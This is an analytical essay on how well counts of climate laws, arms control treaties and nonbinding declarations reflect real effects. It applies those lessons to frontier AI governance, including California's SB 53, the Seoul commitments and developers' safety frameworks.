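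Year effects can also hide the benefits of policy. Early subsidies for solar power in a few countries helped create a market that lowered the price of panels everywhere. A comparison between countries misses this benefit because countries without subsidies gain from it too. The benefit may be large, since solar and wind power avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to UNEP figures reported by Xinhua.

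Political will is the hardest of the three to account for. When voters become more worried about the climate, a country may pass more laws, while its cities build cycle lanes and its companies cut emissions to please customers. The country effect removes only the part of this concern that stays constant over time. The finding that laws matter more where the rule of law is strong makes a causal effect more likely, because if laws merely reflected public concern, their link to emissions should depend less on the courts. But countries with a strong rule of law also tend to be richer, which gives them other ways to cut emissions.

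Stechemesser and colleagues reduce some of these problems by looking for sudden changes, since public opinion usually moves slowly. But other events can still coincide with a policy. One of the successes they identify is American transport in the late 2000s, when the government introduced efficiency standards and tax incentives for cleaner vehicles. Oil prices also reached a record in 2008, during a deep recession. The model accounts for the fall in GDP, but probably not for all the combined effects of high oil prices and a recession on driving.

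A rough calculation shows how often a policy and a drop in emissions might coincide by chance. The 1,500 policies average about nine for each sector in each country over 25 years. If they had arrived at random times, an unrelated drop would have a 52% chance of coming within two years after a policy. The chance rises to 77% if the policy can come up to two years before or after the drop. In fact, 63 of the 69 drops (91%) matched a policy, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, though some of the matches may well be coincidences. If policies arrive in bundles, coincidences would be rarer than this calculation suggests.

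Comparing companies within one country controls for political will better than comparing countries does, because the companies share an electorate and face similar fuel prices. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers inside the EU's carbon market with similar ones outside it, and found that the market cut emissions at the companies it covered by 14–16%. This is stronger causal evidence than either international study offers, but it concerns one policy in one sector of one country.

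Reviews that combine many such evaluations also find that policies cut emissions. EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports that UNEP examined more than 220 evaluations and found electricity-sector emissions to be on average 9% lower than they would have been without the policies studied. This average may overstate the effect of a typical policy, because researchers may choose to evaluate unusually important policies and journals may prefer to publish successes. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Ex-Post Evaluations on the Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combines studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes and estimates that they cut emissions by 5–21%, or by 4–15% after a correction for publication bias.

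### Measuring how strict policies are

Sweden has taxed carbon at more than $100 a tonne and Poland at less than $1, but each tax adds one to a count of carbon taxes. The OECD has built two measures that reflect such differences. Its Environmental Policy Stringency index rates 13 kinds of policy, including taxes, emission limits and support for clean technology, from 0 to 6. A newer and broader database, the Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework, rates 56 kinds of policy and other climate action from 0 to 10. Stechemesser and colleagues took their policies from this database.

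In the newer database, a policy's score depends on how strict it is compared with policies from all the countries and years covered. A 10 means that a policy is among the strictest any of these governments has tried, but it may still be too lenient to meet the Paris goal. The OECD also had to decide how to combine different kinds of policy, such as a petrol tax and a building code, into one number.

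Weighted counts of AI laws and climate laws both require choosing weights, but climate researchers can test their choices. If countries with rising scores do not cut emissions faster than others, after allowing for growth and fuel prices, the weights are probably wrong. Researchers could also compare two sets of weights and keep the one that better predicts emissions in later years. Nobody can yet run such tests for severe AI risk, so badly wrong weights could stay in use indefinitely.

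### Which lessons apply to AI

Some of the climate findings can be applied to AI even without a measure of harm. Rogelj and colleagues asked three questions about net-zero targets that also suit a developer's safety pledge: whether it is binding, whether there is a plan for keeping it, and whether the company's current conduct is consistent with it. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, for example, was never binding. The warning about weak targets also applies, because a high rate of compliance with California's SB 53 could mean that companies are careful or that the frameworks they wrote for themselves require little.

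Climate laws have been found to work mainly where they are acts of parliament and the rule of law is strong. This is a reason to discount many entries in AI tallies, since only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues studied were in binding law. If AI policy resembles climate policy in this respect, the average entry in a list of AI policies will have less effect than the average act of parliament on climate.

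It is less clear that AI regulators should copy the successful combinations. Carbon prices work well with other measures because they make pollution more expensive throughout the economy, and there is no obvious equivalent for AI risk. A duty to test models might work better with outside audits and whistleblower protection, since each could expose failures of the others, but the climate studies don't test this.

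The percentages do not apply to AI laws. Eskander and Fankhauser studied 133 countries over 18 years, which gave them about 2,400 yearly observations of emissions, which governments and researchers had measured in similar ways. The laws on frontier AI developers come from the EU and three US states, and most are too recent to have had much effect. Even with a perfect measure of AI risk, researchers would have very few cases to compare.

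An average effect is also less meaningful for a weakest-link risk, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, than for emissions. A study could correctly find that AI laws have a small average benefit without showing whether they affect the company that poses the greatest risk.

Emissions inventories also have limits. UNEP estimates 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, plus or minus 5.5 billion, and the estimated fall from 2024 was only about 0.1 billion. Errors in the two years' totals partly cancel out, but UNEP still could not say whether emissions had risen or fallen. Countries are also still developing the reporting system. The G20 countries only recently submitted their first progress reports under the Paris Agreement. *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026) uses these reports to examine whether the countries are on track.

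Timing also makes the effects of AI laws hard to measure. The estimated effect of a climate law more than doubled after its first three years, presumably because power stations and factories take a long time to replace. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, so a similar study could not distinguish its early and later effects until 2029. By then, the law would apply to models several generations newer than those lawmakers had in mind.

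## Arms control treaties: signatures compared with behaviour

Climate researchers can compare laws with measured emissions. Researchers who study treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have no such yearly measurement, because the attacks that governments hope to prevent are rare or have never happened. Arms control is more like AI in this respect, but it has a much longer history, and evidence of what governments did after signing has come out, sometimes decades later.

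### Two treaties with misleading counts

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was among its first parties. It also ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and expanded after the Soviet Union signed. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Defectors described the programme to Western governments from 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. For 17 years, a count of the treaty's parties included the Soviet Union as a country that had given up biological weapons.

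The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the possession, use and threatened use of nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, as Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) notes, and neither has any of the 33 "umbrella" states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states still have more than 12,000 warheads between them. The treaty's parties seem to be keeping their promise, but they have no nuclear weapons to give up, and nearly all had already promised in an earlier treaty not to acquire any.

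Supporters of the ban argue that it works indirectly. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor says that each new member adds to the political pressure for disarmament and rules out relying on an ally's nuclear weapons in future. The parties can also do some good without the nuclear powers. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they ended their first review conference on December 4, 2026 by agreeing to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, though they put off creating a trust fund. These may be real benefits, but the number of parties doesn't measure them, and it is even weaker evidence about the arsenals.

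### What a high rate of compliance shows

The Soviet case is unusual, because states keep most of their treaty promises. *On Compliance* (1993), an influential paper by the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, starts from this observation and argues that states seldom break treaties on purpose. It attributes most failures to ambiguous wording, governments' lack of capacity to do what they promised, and social and economic changes they cannot control. If this is right, clearer rules, technical help and more openness will improve compliance more than sanctions, which are costly and which only powerful states can impose.

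Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it might show only that most treaties require little of states. They compared counting violations to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that stops rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier pieces. Judging a treaty also requires knowing its "depth", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

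A model of two countries with 100% tariffs shows why the depth of an agreement matters. Each country would like the other to lower its tariffs while keeping its own. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. With larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Countries that are unwilling to punish each other will therefore sign shallow agreements and comply with them.

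Some arms control agreements did little to restrain the countries that signed them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of launchers for their long-range land-based missiles, but the United States was not building any and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. Their next agreement, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Later treaties were stricter. The first START treaty, for example, cut warheads by 40%, but it came as the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is hard to tell how much difference the treaty made.

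Downs and colleagues also disputed the claim that violations are rarely deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was among the most ambitious arms control agreements, and it had some of the worst compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Ambiguous wording cannot explain the difference, and neither can a lack of capacity, since complying would have meant building less.

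This is a strong objection to measuring success by compliance rates. It is weaker as evidence that treaties achieve little, because measuring a treaty's depth requires estimating what states would have done without it, which is itself in dispute. California's SB 53 is shallow in this sense for companies that were already following a safety framework.

### Whether treaties constrain states or screen them

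The effect of signing a treaty is easier to study in finance than in arms control because governments' currency rules are public. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In a 2000 study, the political scientist Beth Simmons compared countries that had accepted this duty with countries that had not, using data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997.

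Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. This 50-point gap could exist even if signing had no effect. For example, governments committed to open markets might restrict payments 20% of the time and other governments 80%, whether or not they sign. If 90% of signatories and 7% of non-signatories were committed, the two groups would restrict payments 26% and 76% of the time, as in the data. Simmons controlled for differences she could measure, such as economic growth and the balance of payments, and still found that signatories were up to 27 points less likely to impose restrictions.

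von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that this estimate still left out causes nobody had measured, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF also usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Countries may therefore have signed because they had already changed.

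Her correction uses two linked equations, here in simplified form:

propensity to sign = measured factors + *u*

propensity to restrict payments = measured factors + *e*

The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything the data leave out. If a hidden commitment to open markets makes a government both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions, *u* and *e* move in opposite directions. In an ordinary comparison, the effect of that commitment looks like an effect of the treaty. Von Stein estimated the correlation between *u* and *e* among signatories at −0.53, which is evidence of strong selection. After removing the effect of selection, she calculated how likely an average non-signatory would have been to restrict payments if it had signed.

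| Estimate | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| Raw difference | 50 points |
| Simmons, allowing for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein, first year after a country lifts its restrictions | 13 points |
| von Stein, later years | Almost no difference |

These results suggest that the treaty mostly screened countries rather than constraining them. A signature was still useful to investors, because a country had to do a lot to qualify. But signatories would probably have behaved much the same way without signing.

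Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a government may sign a treaty because it intends to comply and still be constrained by it later, resisting the temptation to impose restrictions because it has staked its reputation. They also found technical faults in von Stein's model, including a variable that predicted signing almost perfectly, which made the estimates unreliable. When they removed the correction for selection but kept her other choices, the estimated effect a year after the last restriction rose only from 13 to 16 points. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the passage of time.

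Simmons and Hopkins then matched between 42 and 47 new signatories with non-signatories that had similar records of restrictions and similar economies. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, with a wide margin of error from about 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences between the two groups. In a later review, Simmons called the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect".

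The dispute is unresolved, but even the estimates most favourable to the treaty are about half the raw difference. Crediting Article VIII with all of its signatories' good behaviour would therefore overstate its effect roughly twofold, and perhaps by much more.

### Evidence on nuclear weapons and on treaties in general

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons. All other parties commit never to acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, points out that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. Some parties have tried, including Iraq, whose secret programme came close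 to success before the 1991 Gulf War.

Selection is a problem here too, because states with no interest in nuclear weapons lose little by joining the NPT. South Africa, for example, dismantled its own weapons before it joined in 1991. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to adjust for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating each state's general willingness to make treaty commitments. They found that states that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

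This is probably the best statistical evidence that a weapons treaty constrains its members, but it is not conclusive. A state's willingness to join other treaties may not indicate how much it wants nuclear weapons. Only about 20 states have ever pursued them, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised 13 quantitative studies of the question, and results in this literature vary. Comparisons between members and non-members may also miss part of the treaty's benefit. If Egypt's membership reassures a neighbour that has not joined, that neighbour has less reason to build a weapon, which narrows the gap between members and non-members.

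*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) covers many more fields. They include the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security and trade, according to York University's *Landmark study finds most international treaties ineffective*. Steven Hoffman, who led the review, says on the Democracy Without Borders website that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, then pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

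Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields, enforcement was the only design feature under governments' control that seemed able to make treaties work better, and Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. These results fit the argument of Downs and colleagues, since trading partners can easily retaliate against each other. They also make the IMF studies a doubtful guide to arms control, because those studies come from the field in which treaties work best.

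The finding on enforcement may reflect selection, because states are more willing to accept penalties in a treaty they expect to keep. Treaties with penalties might therefore have better results even if nobody ever imposed a penalty. Adding penalties to an AI agreement could also lead the least careful developers to stay out.

### The biological and chemical conventions

Two treaties that ban whole classes of weapons differ sharply in how much checking they allow.

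| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Voluntary yearly reports | Compulsory for weapons and relevant industry |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| Organisation | A support unit with a handful of staff | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with several hundred staff |
| Best-known violations | Soviet programme | Syrian attacks, Russian nerve agents |
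| Main sources of evidence | An accident and defectors | International investigators and laboratories, and national intelligence |

By July 2023, members of the chemical convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, and OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction. That total is close to a direct measurement of lower risk. The biological convention has nothing comparable. The United States destroyed its biological weapons, but President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, before the convention existed.

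Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not prevent violations. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in several later attacks. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. In March 2018 somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury, and the British government held Russia responsible. In both cases the danger came from chemicals the government had left out of the declaration that inspectors verified. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

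The number of known violations is a poor basis for ranking the two conventions, because investigators find more violations when they have the power to look. A secret biological programme today could go unnoticed for years, as the Soviet one did. Comparing the conventions also doesn't isolate the effect of inspections, since the chemical convention began after the Cold War and chemical stockpiles are bulkier and harder to hide than biological ones. Still, destruction that inspectors have watched is much better evidence than a promise. According to the review *Our WMD treaties are working*, agreements on these weapons have been effective overall, though some have had more impact than others.

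### Why inspections can reveal too much

Inspections are useful, but states rarely agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one that might secretly arm and one that wants to check. The checks have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but an inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. If the checks reveal too much, the inspecting state may do better by using that knowledge to attack than by keeping the agreement.

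Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the state that might arm will comply if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, *G* is what the state gains if it does, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the reward for compliance, which the state loses if the other side discovers its effort. The other side always discovers a successful effort, and τ is the chance that it detects one that has not yet succeeded. With invented values of 20% for λ, 20 for *G*, 1 for *k* and 5 for *S*, the agreement works only if τ is at least 50%. If the state could arm a little faster, with λ at 25%, τ would have to be at least 73%.

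There is also an upper limit on how thorough inspections can be. Suppose the inspected state becomes too vulnerable once checks can detect 60% of secret efforts. In the first case, the two sides can agree on any level between 50% and 60%. In the second case, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race. Without the upper limit, they could always find a level of inspection that worked, however strong the temptation to cheat.

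Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States therefore could not be sure the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count without entering the other's territory.

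The evidence from the period between the world wars is more mixed. Coe and Vaynman say that the period's most successful agreement limited large warships because spies could reliably verify their construction. But Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations. Both may be partly right, since several of the best-documented violations involved cruisers and aircraft carriers rather than battleships. Even so, verification without inspections may have been less reliable than the theory suggests.

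Checking an agreement to pause AI development could raise the same problem. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector would need to know what the computers inside were doing, which might expose trade secrets, military projects or model weights. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be harder to verify when a banned activity closely resembles a permitted one. Training a forbidden model may look much like training an allowed one. A method that revealed only how much computing power a developer had used for training would ease the problem.

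Detecting violations is also of little use if nobody acts on them. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argued in an August paper that the US government is usually reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

### Expiry and withdrawal

New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. According to allAfrica, this left the two countries' strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. A count of treaties in force would have changed only when New START expired, but much of its value was lost earlier. Inspectors made their last visits in early 2020, before the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

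The NPT has kept nearly all its members, but its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. According to Arete News's summary of the dispute, the IAEA has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran says war made inspections impossible. A list of the treaty's members does not show that the IAEA has lost this information.

Withdrawals can be evidence that a treaty mattered. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026. Instead of staying in and acquiring mines anyway, they accepted the political damage of leaving, so they probably took the promise seriously. But it restrained them only while they felt reasonably secure, which is when they had least use for mines. Anthropic also openly withdrew its promise to pause once the disadvantages of keeping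 it seemed too great.

### When a signature is informative

Like an unenforced company pledge, the Biological Weapons Convention was as easy to sign for a government that planned to cheat as for one that planned to comply, so the Soviet signature revealed almost nothing about how the Soviet Union would behave. Acceptance of Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement was more informative because the IMF usually checked a country's conduct first. Inspections after signing can also make a signature more informative, because they can deter governments that plan to cheat from signing.

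Whether a treaty made a difference depends on its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. South Africa's accession to the NPT was good evidence that it would remain without nuclear weapons, but it had disarmed before it joined, so the treaty cannot have caused all of that disarmament. A signature can show that the overall danger is falling only if the signatory's behaviour affects that danger.

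| Treaty | Change it requires | Chance of detecting a breach | Do the states that matter most belong? | What a new signature reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological convention | Large for a state with a programme, small for others | Low | Mostly | Little |
| Chemical convention | Large for a state with a stockpile | High for declared sites, lower for hidden ones | Mostly | A fair amount |
| NPT | Large for a state that could build a weapon and wants one | Fairly high where inspectors have access | Mostly, but five may keep their weapons | A fair amount, if the state could build a weapon |
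| Nuclear ban | Small for nearly all current parties | Fairly high for parties under IAEA inspection | No | Mainly the state's political position |

The Seoul commitments on AI have better membership than the nuclear ban, since most of the leading American developers signed. But they resemble the biological convention in that nobody checked the companies' conduct before they signed. If an independent auditor had to approve a company's safety practices before it could join, membership would be good evidence that those practices were careful when it joined, even if the pledge changed nothing afterwards.

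## Whether nonbinding declarations lead to binding rules

A nonbinding declaration is a joint statement by states that creates no legal duty. It could reduce risk later by leading to binding rules, even if it changes nobody's conduct at the time. Many people who treat AI summits and pledges as progress hope this will happen. Others think governments and companies sign declarations instead of binding rules, or to delay them.

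### How a declaration could lead to a law

A declaration can give later negotiators a shared vocabulary, so they don't have to start by arguing over what an "AI system" is. It can also serve as a focal point, an obvious standard for parties who mainly want to do the same as each other. The legal scholars Guzman and Meyer note that this can be enough to produce compliance in such cases. Campaigners can cite a declaration to put pressure on their own government. Organisations may also get used to following it, so a legislature meets less resistance when it makes the practice compulsory.

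*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms, or standards of appropriate behaviour, spread between countries. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to accept a norm. If enough governments do, the norm reaches a tipping point, after which others adopt it because they want to conform or look legitimate. Eventually people take it for granted. Women's suffrage followed this pattern. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty countries to adopt it, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, including some that faced no such pressure.

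According to Finnemore and Sikkink, norms rarely reach the tipping point where they start to spread by themselves before about a third of countries have adopted them. If so, a count of adopters shows how close a norm is to that point. This is probably the best theoretical argument for counting policies. But nobody can say in advance exactly where the tipping point lies, and many norms never reach one.

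Which countries adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm's goal is compromised without it. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. For frontier AI, the critical states include at least the United States and China. A norm can spread without every critical state, as the landmine ban did when more than 120 countries signed it in 1997 without the United States. But a weakest-link risk depends on the least careful developer, and a norm could spread almost everywhere without covering that developer.

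Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how people justify themselves, since nobody needs to explain breaking a rule that others don't recognise. The United States gave reasons for keeping landmines in South Korea, which suggests it recognised the emerging norm. By this test, Anthropic's long public explanation for dropping its promise to pause is a sign that a norm existed, even though it did not stop the company.

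### When soft law hardens and when it competes

Scholars call binding agreements hard law and nonbinding ones soft law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) follows the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal in treating the difference as a matter of degree. An agreement is harder if it creates a legal obligation, its rules are precise, and a third party has the power to interpret and apply them. California's SB 53 is binding but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so a pledge that becomes law can still be fairly soft.

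Abbott and Snidal wrote in 2000 that states sometimes design soft law as "a way station to harder legalization", but often prefer it for its own sake. Soft law is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and leaves states free to adjust as they learn. These advantages also give states reasons to keep an agreement soft. In later work, Abbott and Snidal described three routes to deeper cooperation. States can start with a broad framework treaty and add detail, with a few members and admit more, or with a nonbinding text and make it binding.

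Shaffer and Pollack argue that a state that dislikes an existing rule may promote a competing one in another forum to weaken it, a possibility they say earlier scholars had overlooked. They expect this when powerful states disagree over who should bear the costs and several international bodies deal with the same subject, as in the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. Where powerful states agree, soft law is more likely to prepare the way for hard law or fill in its details. Because the argument concerns rivalry between rules, it only indirectly supports the idea that declarations delay regulation.

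### A voluntary procedure that became a treaty

Trade in hazardous chemicals is a good example of nonbinding rules that became binding. In the 1980s, exporters could sell pesticides banned in their own countries to countries with little capacity to monitor them. According to the official history on the Rotterdam Convention's website, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) launched a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme followed with guidelines on chemicals in 1987. In 1989 the FAO and the Environment Programme added a procedure called prior informed consent, which gives governments information about a hazardous chemical so that they can decide whether to accept imports of it. According to the FAO, the two bodies ran the procedure as a joint programme from 1992 until governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention, a binding treaty, in September 1998.

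Until the treaty came into force in February 2004, governments applied its procedure voluntarily, and more than 170 countries named national authorities to operate it.

The treaty clearly drew on the voluntary texts. Its preamble, in UNEP's copy, mentions the voluntary procedure and both instruments that contained it. Hough writes that the treaty made Article 9 of the FAO's code binding.

It is less certain that the voluntary scheme made governments want a treaty. Hough notes that the 1984 Bhopal disaster inspired the code, and it may also have made governments more willing to accept binding rules. The voluntary phase might even have delayed the treaty, which came into force 19 years after the first code, though there is no sign that governments would have accepted one sooner.

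Official histories can make such a path look more deliberate than it was. The convention's own history says that the 1992 Rio Earth Summit called for a legally binding instrument by 2000. According to IISD, a think tank that follows environmental negotiations, governments called only for full participation in the procedure by 2000, "including possible mandatory applications", which suggests that a treaty was still just an option.

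### A declaration that stayed a declaration

Governments had been negotiating a global forest convention to sign at the same summit in Rio, according to IIED, a research institute. Malaysia defended its right to exploit its forests. India suspected that rich countries wanted to use tropical forests as carbon sinks to avoid cutting their own emissions. Governments settled for the United Nations' *Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles for a Global Consensus* (1992).

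In 2007, governments adopted the United Nations' *Non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests*. It refers to the 1992 statement, much as the chemicals treaty refers to the voluntary procedure, but like that statement, it is not binding. Borrowed language is therefore evidence that one text influenced another, but not that either is becoming law.

Dimitrov (2005) argues in *Hostage to Norms* that such efforts continue partly because a norm of environmental cooperation stops governments from leaving failed initiatives. On this account, the norm is part of the reason every state takes part in the United Nations Forum on Forests. Dimitrov also argues that the norm encourages hollow institutions, and that states sometimes design "decoy" institutions whose function is to "preempt governance". If this is right, universal membership may show only that a body requires very little of its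 members.

Governments were already divided over forests before they adopted the 1992 principles, so the forest case doesn't prove that the principles prevented a treaty. The principles look more like a result of the disagreement than a cause. The contrast with chemicals fits Shaffer and Pollack's theory, since the conflict over forests was about who would give up income and control. Governments finished negotiating the chemicals treaty two years early, which suggests that they disagreed less. They also already had a working procedure to write into the treaty, whereas a general statement of principles gives negotiators much less to build on.

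### Why a list of successes misleads

Many treaties follow earlier declarations, but this does not show that declarations lead to treaties. Suppose governments issue declarations on 150 subjects and none on another 50. Within 20 years, they agree on binding treaties for 20% of the subjects in each group, so the declarations made no difference. Of the 40 treaties, 30 (75%) followed a declaration. A researcher who studied only the treaties could easily conclude that declarations are the normal route to binding law.

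A fair sample would include all the declarations that governments adopted in a given period, whether or not binding rules followed, and similar subjects on which they made no declaration. Researchers would follow both groups for the same length of time. Twenty years would be reasonable, because the chemicals case took 19. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as a binding result, because a treaty that only repeats the declaration's vague language achieves little.

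Selection effects could bias even this comparison in either direction. Declarations will look more effective than they are if governments issue them when a treaty is already likely, and less effective if governments issue them after treaty talks have failed, as happened with forests.

### The AI sequence, link by link

The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both define AI in terms very close to the revised definition, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. The two laws clearly share vocabulary with the OECD, but a definition does not impose any duties.

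The Seoul commitments of May 2024 partly repeat the White House commitments of July 2023. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the Seoul text, lists eight "current best practices" that companies promise to implement. They match the eight White House commitments in the same order, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. In this part of the text, companies that had signed both, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, repeated promises they had already made, so a count of commitments would include those promises twice.

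The main part of the Seoul text is closer to the policy Anthropic had published eight months earlier, in September 2023. Under the Seoul text, companies should set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they can't. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within a few months of Anthropic's. At Seoul, governments were therefore promoting a practice that companies had started.

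The Bletchley summit of November 2023 came between these two steps. The United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration's influence is harder to trace in the wording of later texts, but the summit began the series that led to Seoul. Around that time, Anthropic and other companies described their safety policies to the British government.

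The Seoul summit probably helped the practice spread. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit. The other nine adopted theirs later, after most of them had promised to publish one by a fixed date. The British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories in February 2025, but METR counted only 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Adoption has been slower than the spread Finnemore and Sikkink describe after a tipping point, although relatively few companies build models that the commitments cover.

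The best evidence that voluntary frameworks led to statutes is the California Legislature's finding that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice. Anthropic says the principles behind the frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, and Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for the same rules. Neither provides drafting documents as support, and Anthropic benefits from the credit. The New York and Illinois laws share California's main definitions, so the three laws are not independent evidence that voluntary frameworks lead to legislation.

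The link to the EU is weaker. In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, so the Seoul commitments can't have caused those duties. The commitments could have influenced the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which explains how companies can meet the duties.

| Earlier text | Later text | Evidence that the later text drew on it | Strength |
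|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of AI | EU AI Act, SB 53 | Very similar wording | Strong, but only for the definition |
| White House commitments | Seoul commitments | The same eight items in the same order | Strong |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Seoul commitments | Similar thresholds and promise to stop | Fairly strong |
| Bletchley declaration | Seoul commitments | Same series of summits | Weak for content |
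| Seoul commitments | Later company frameworks | A promise with a deadline, then nine new frameworks | Fairly strong |
| Company frameworks | SB 53 | The Legislature's own findings | Strong |
| Company frameworks and Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | Similar content and statements by outsiders | Moderate |

### What did not become law

California's SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks, which was the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to keep, but it leaves out the most demanding part, the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Such a promise is enforceable only while a company chooses to keep it in its framework. Under the Seoul text, companies were also meant to set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including governments where appropriate, whereas SB 53 lets each developer choose its own.

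Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause. It now addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which may leave its more ambitious safety goals beyond state enforcement. The law probably did not cause the change, since Anthropic gave other reasons for it. Still, a company can weaken a promise around the same time that a milder version becomes law.

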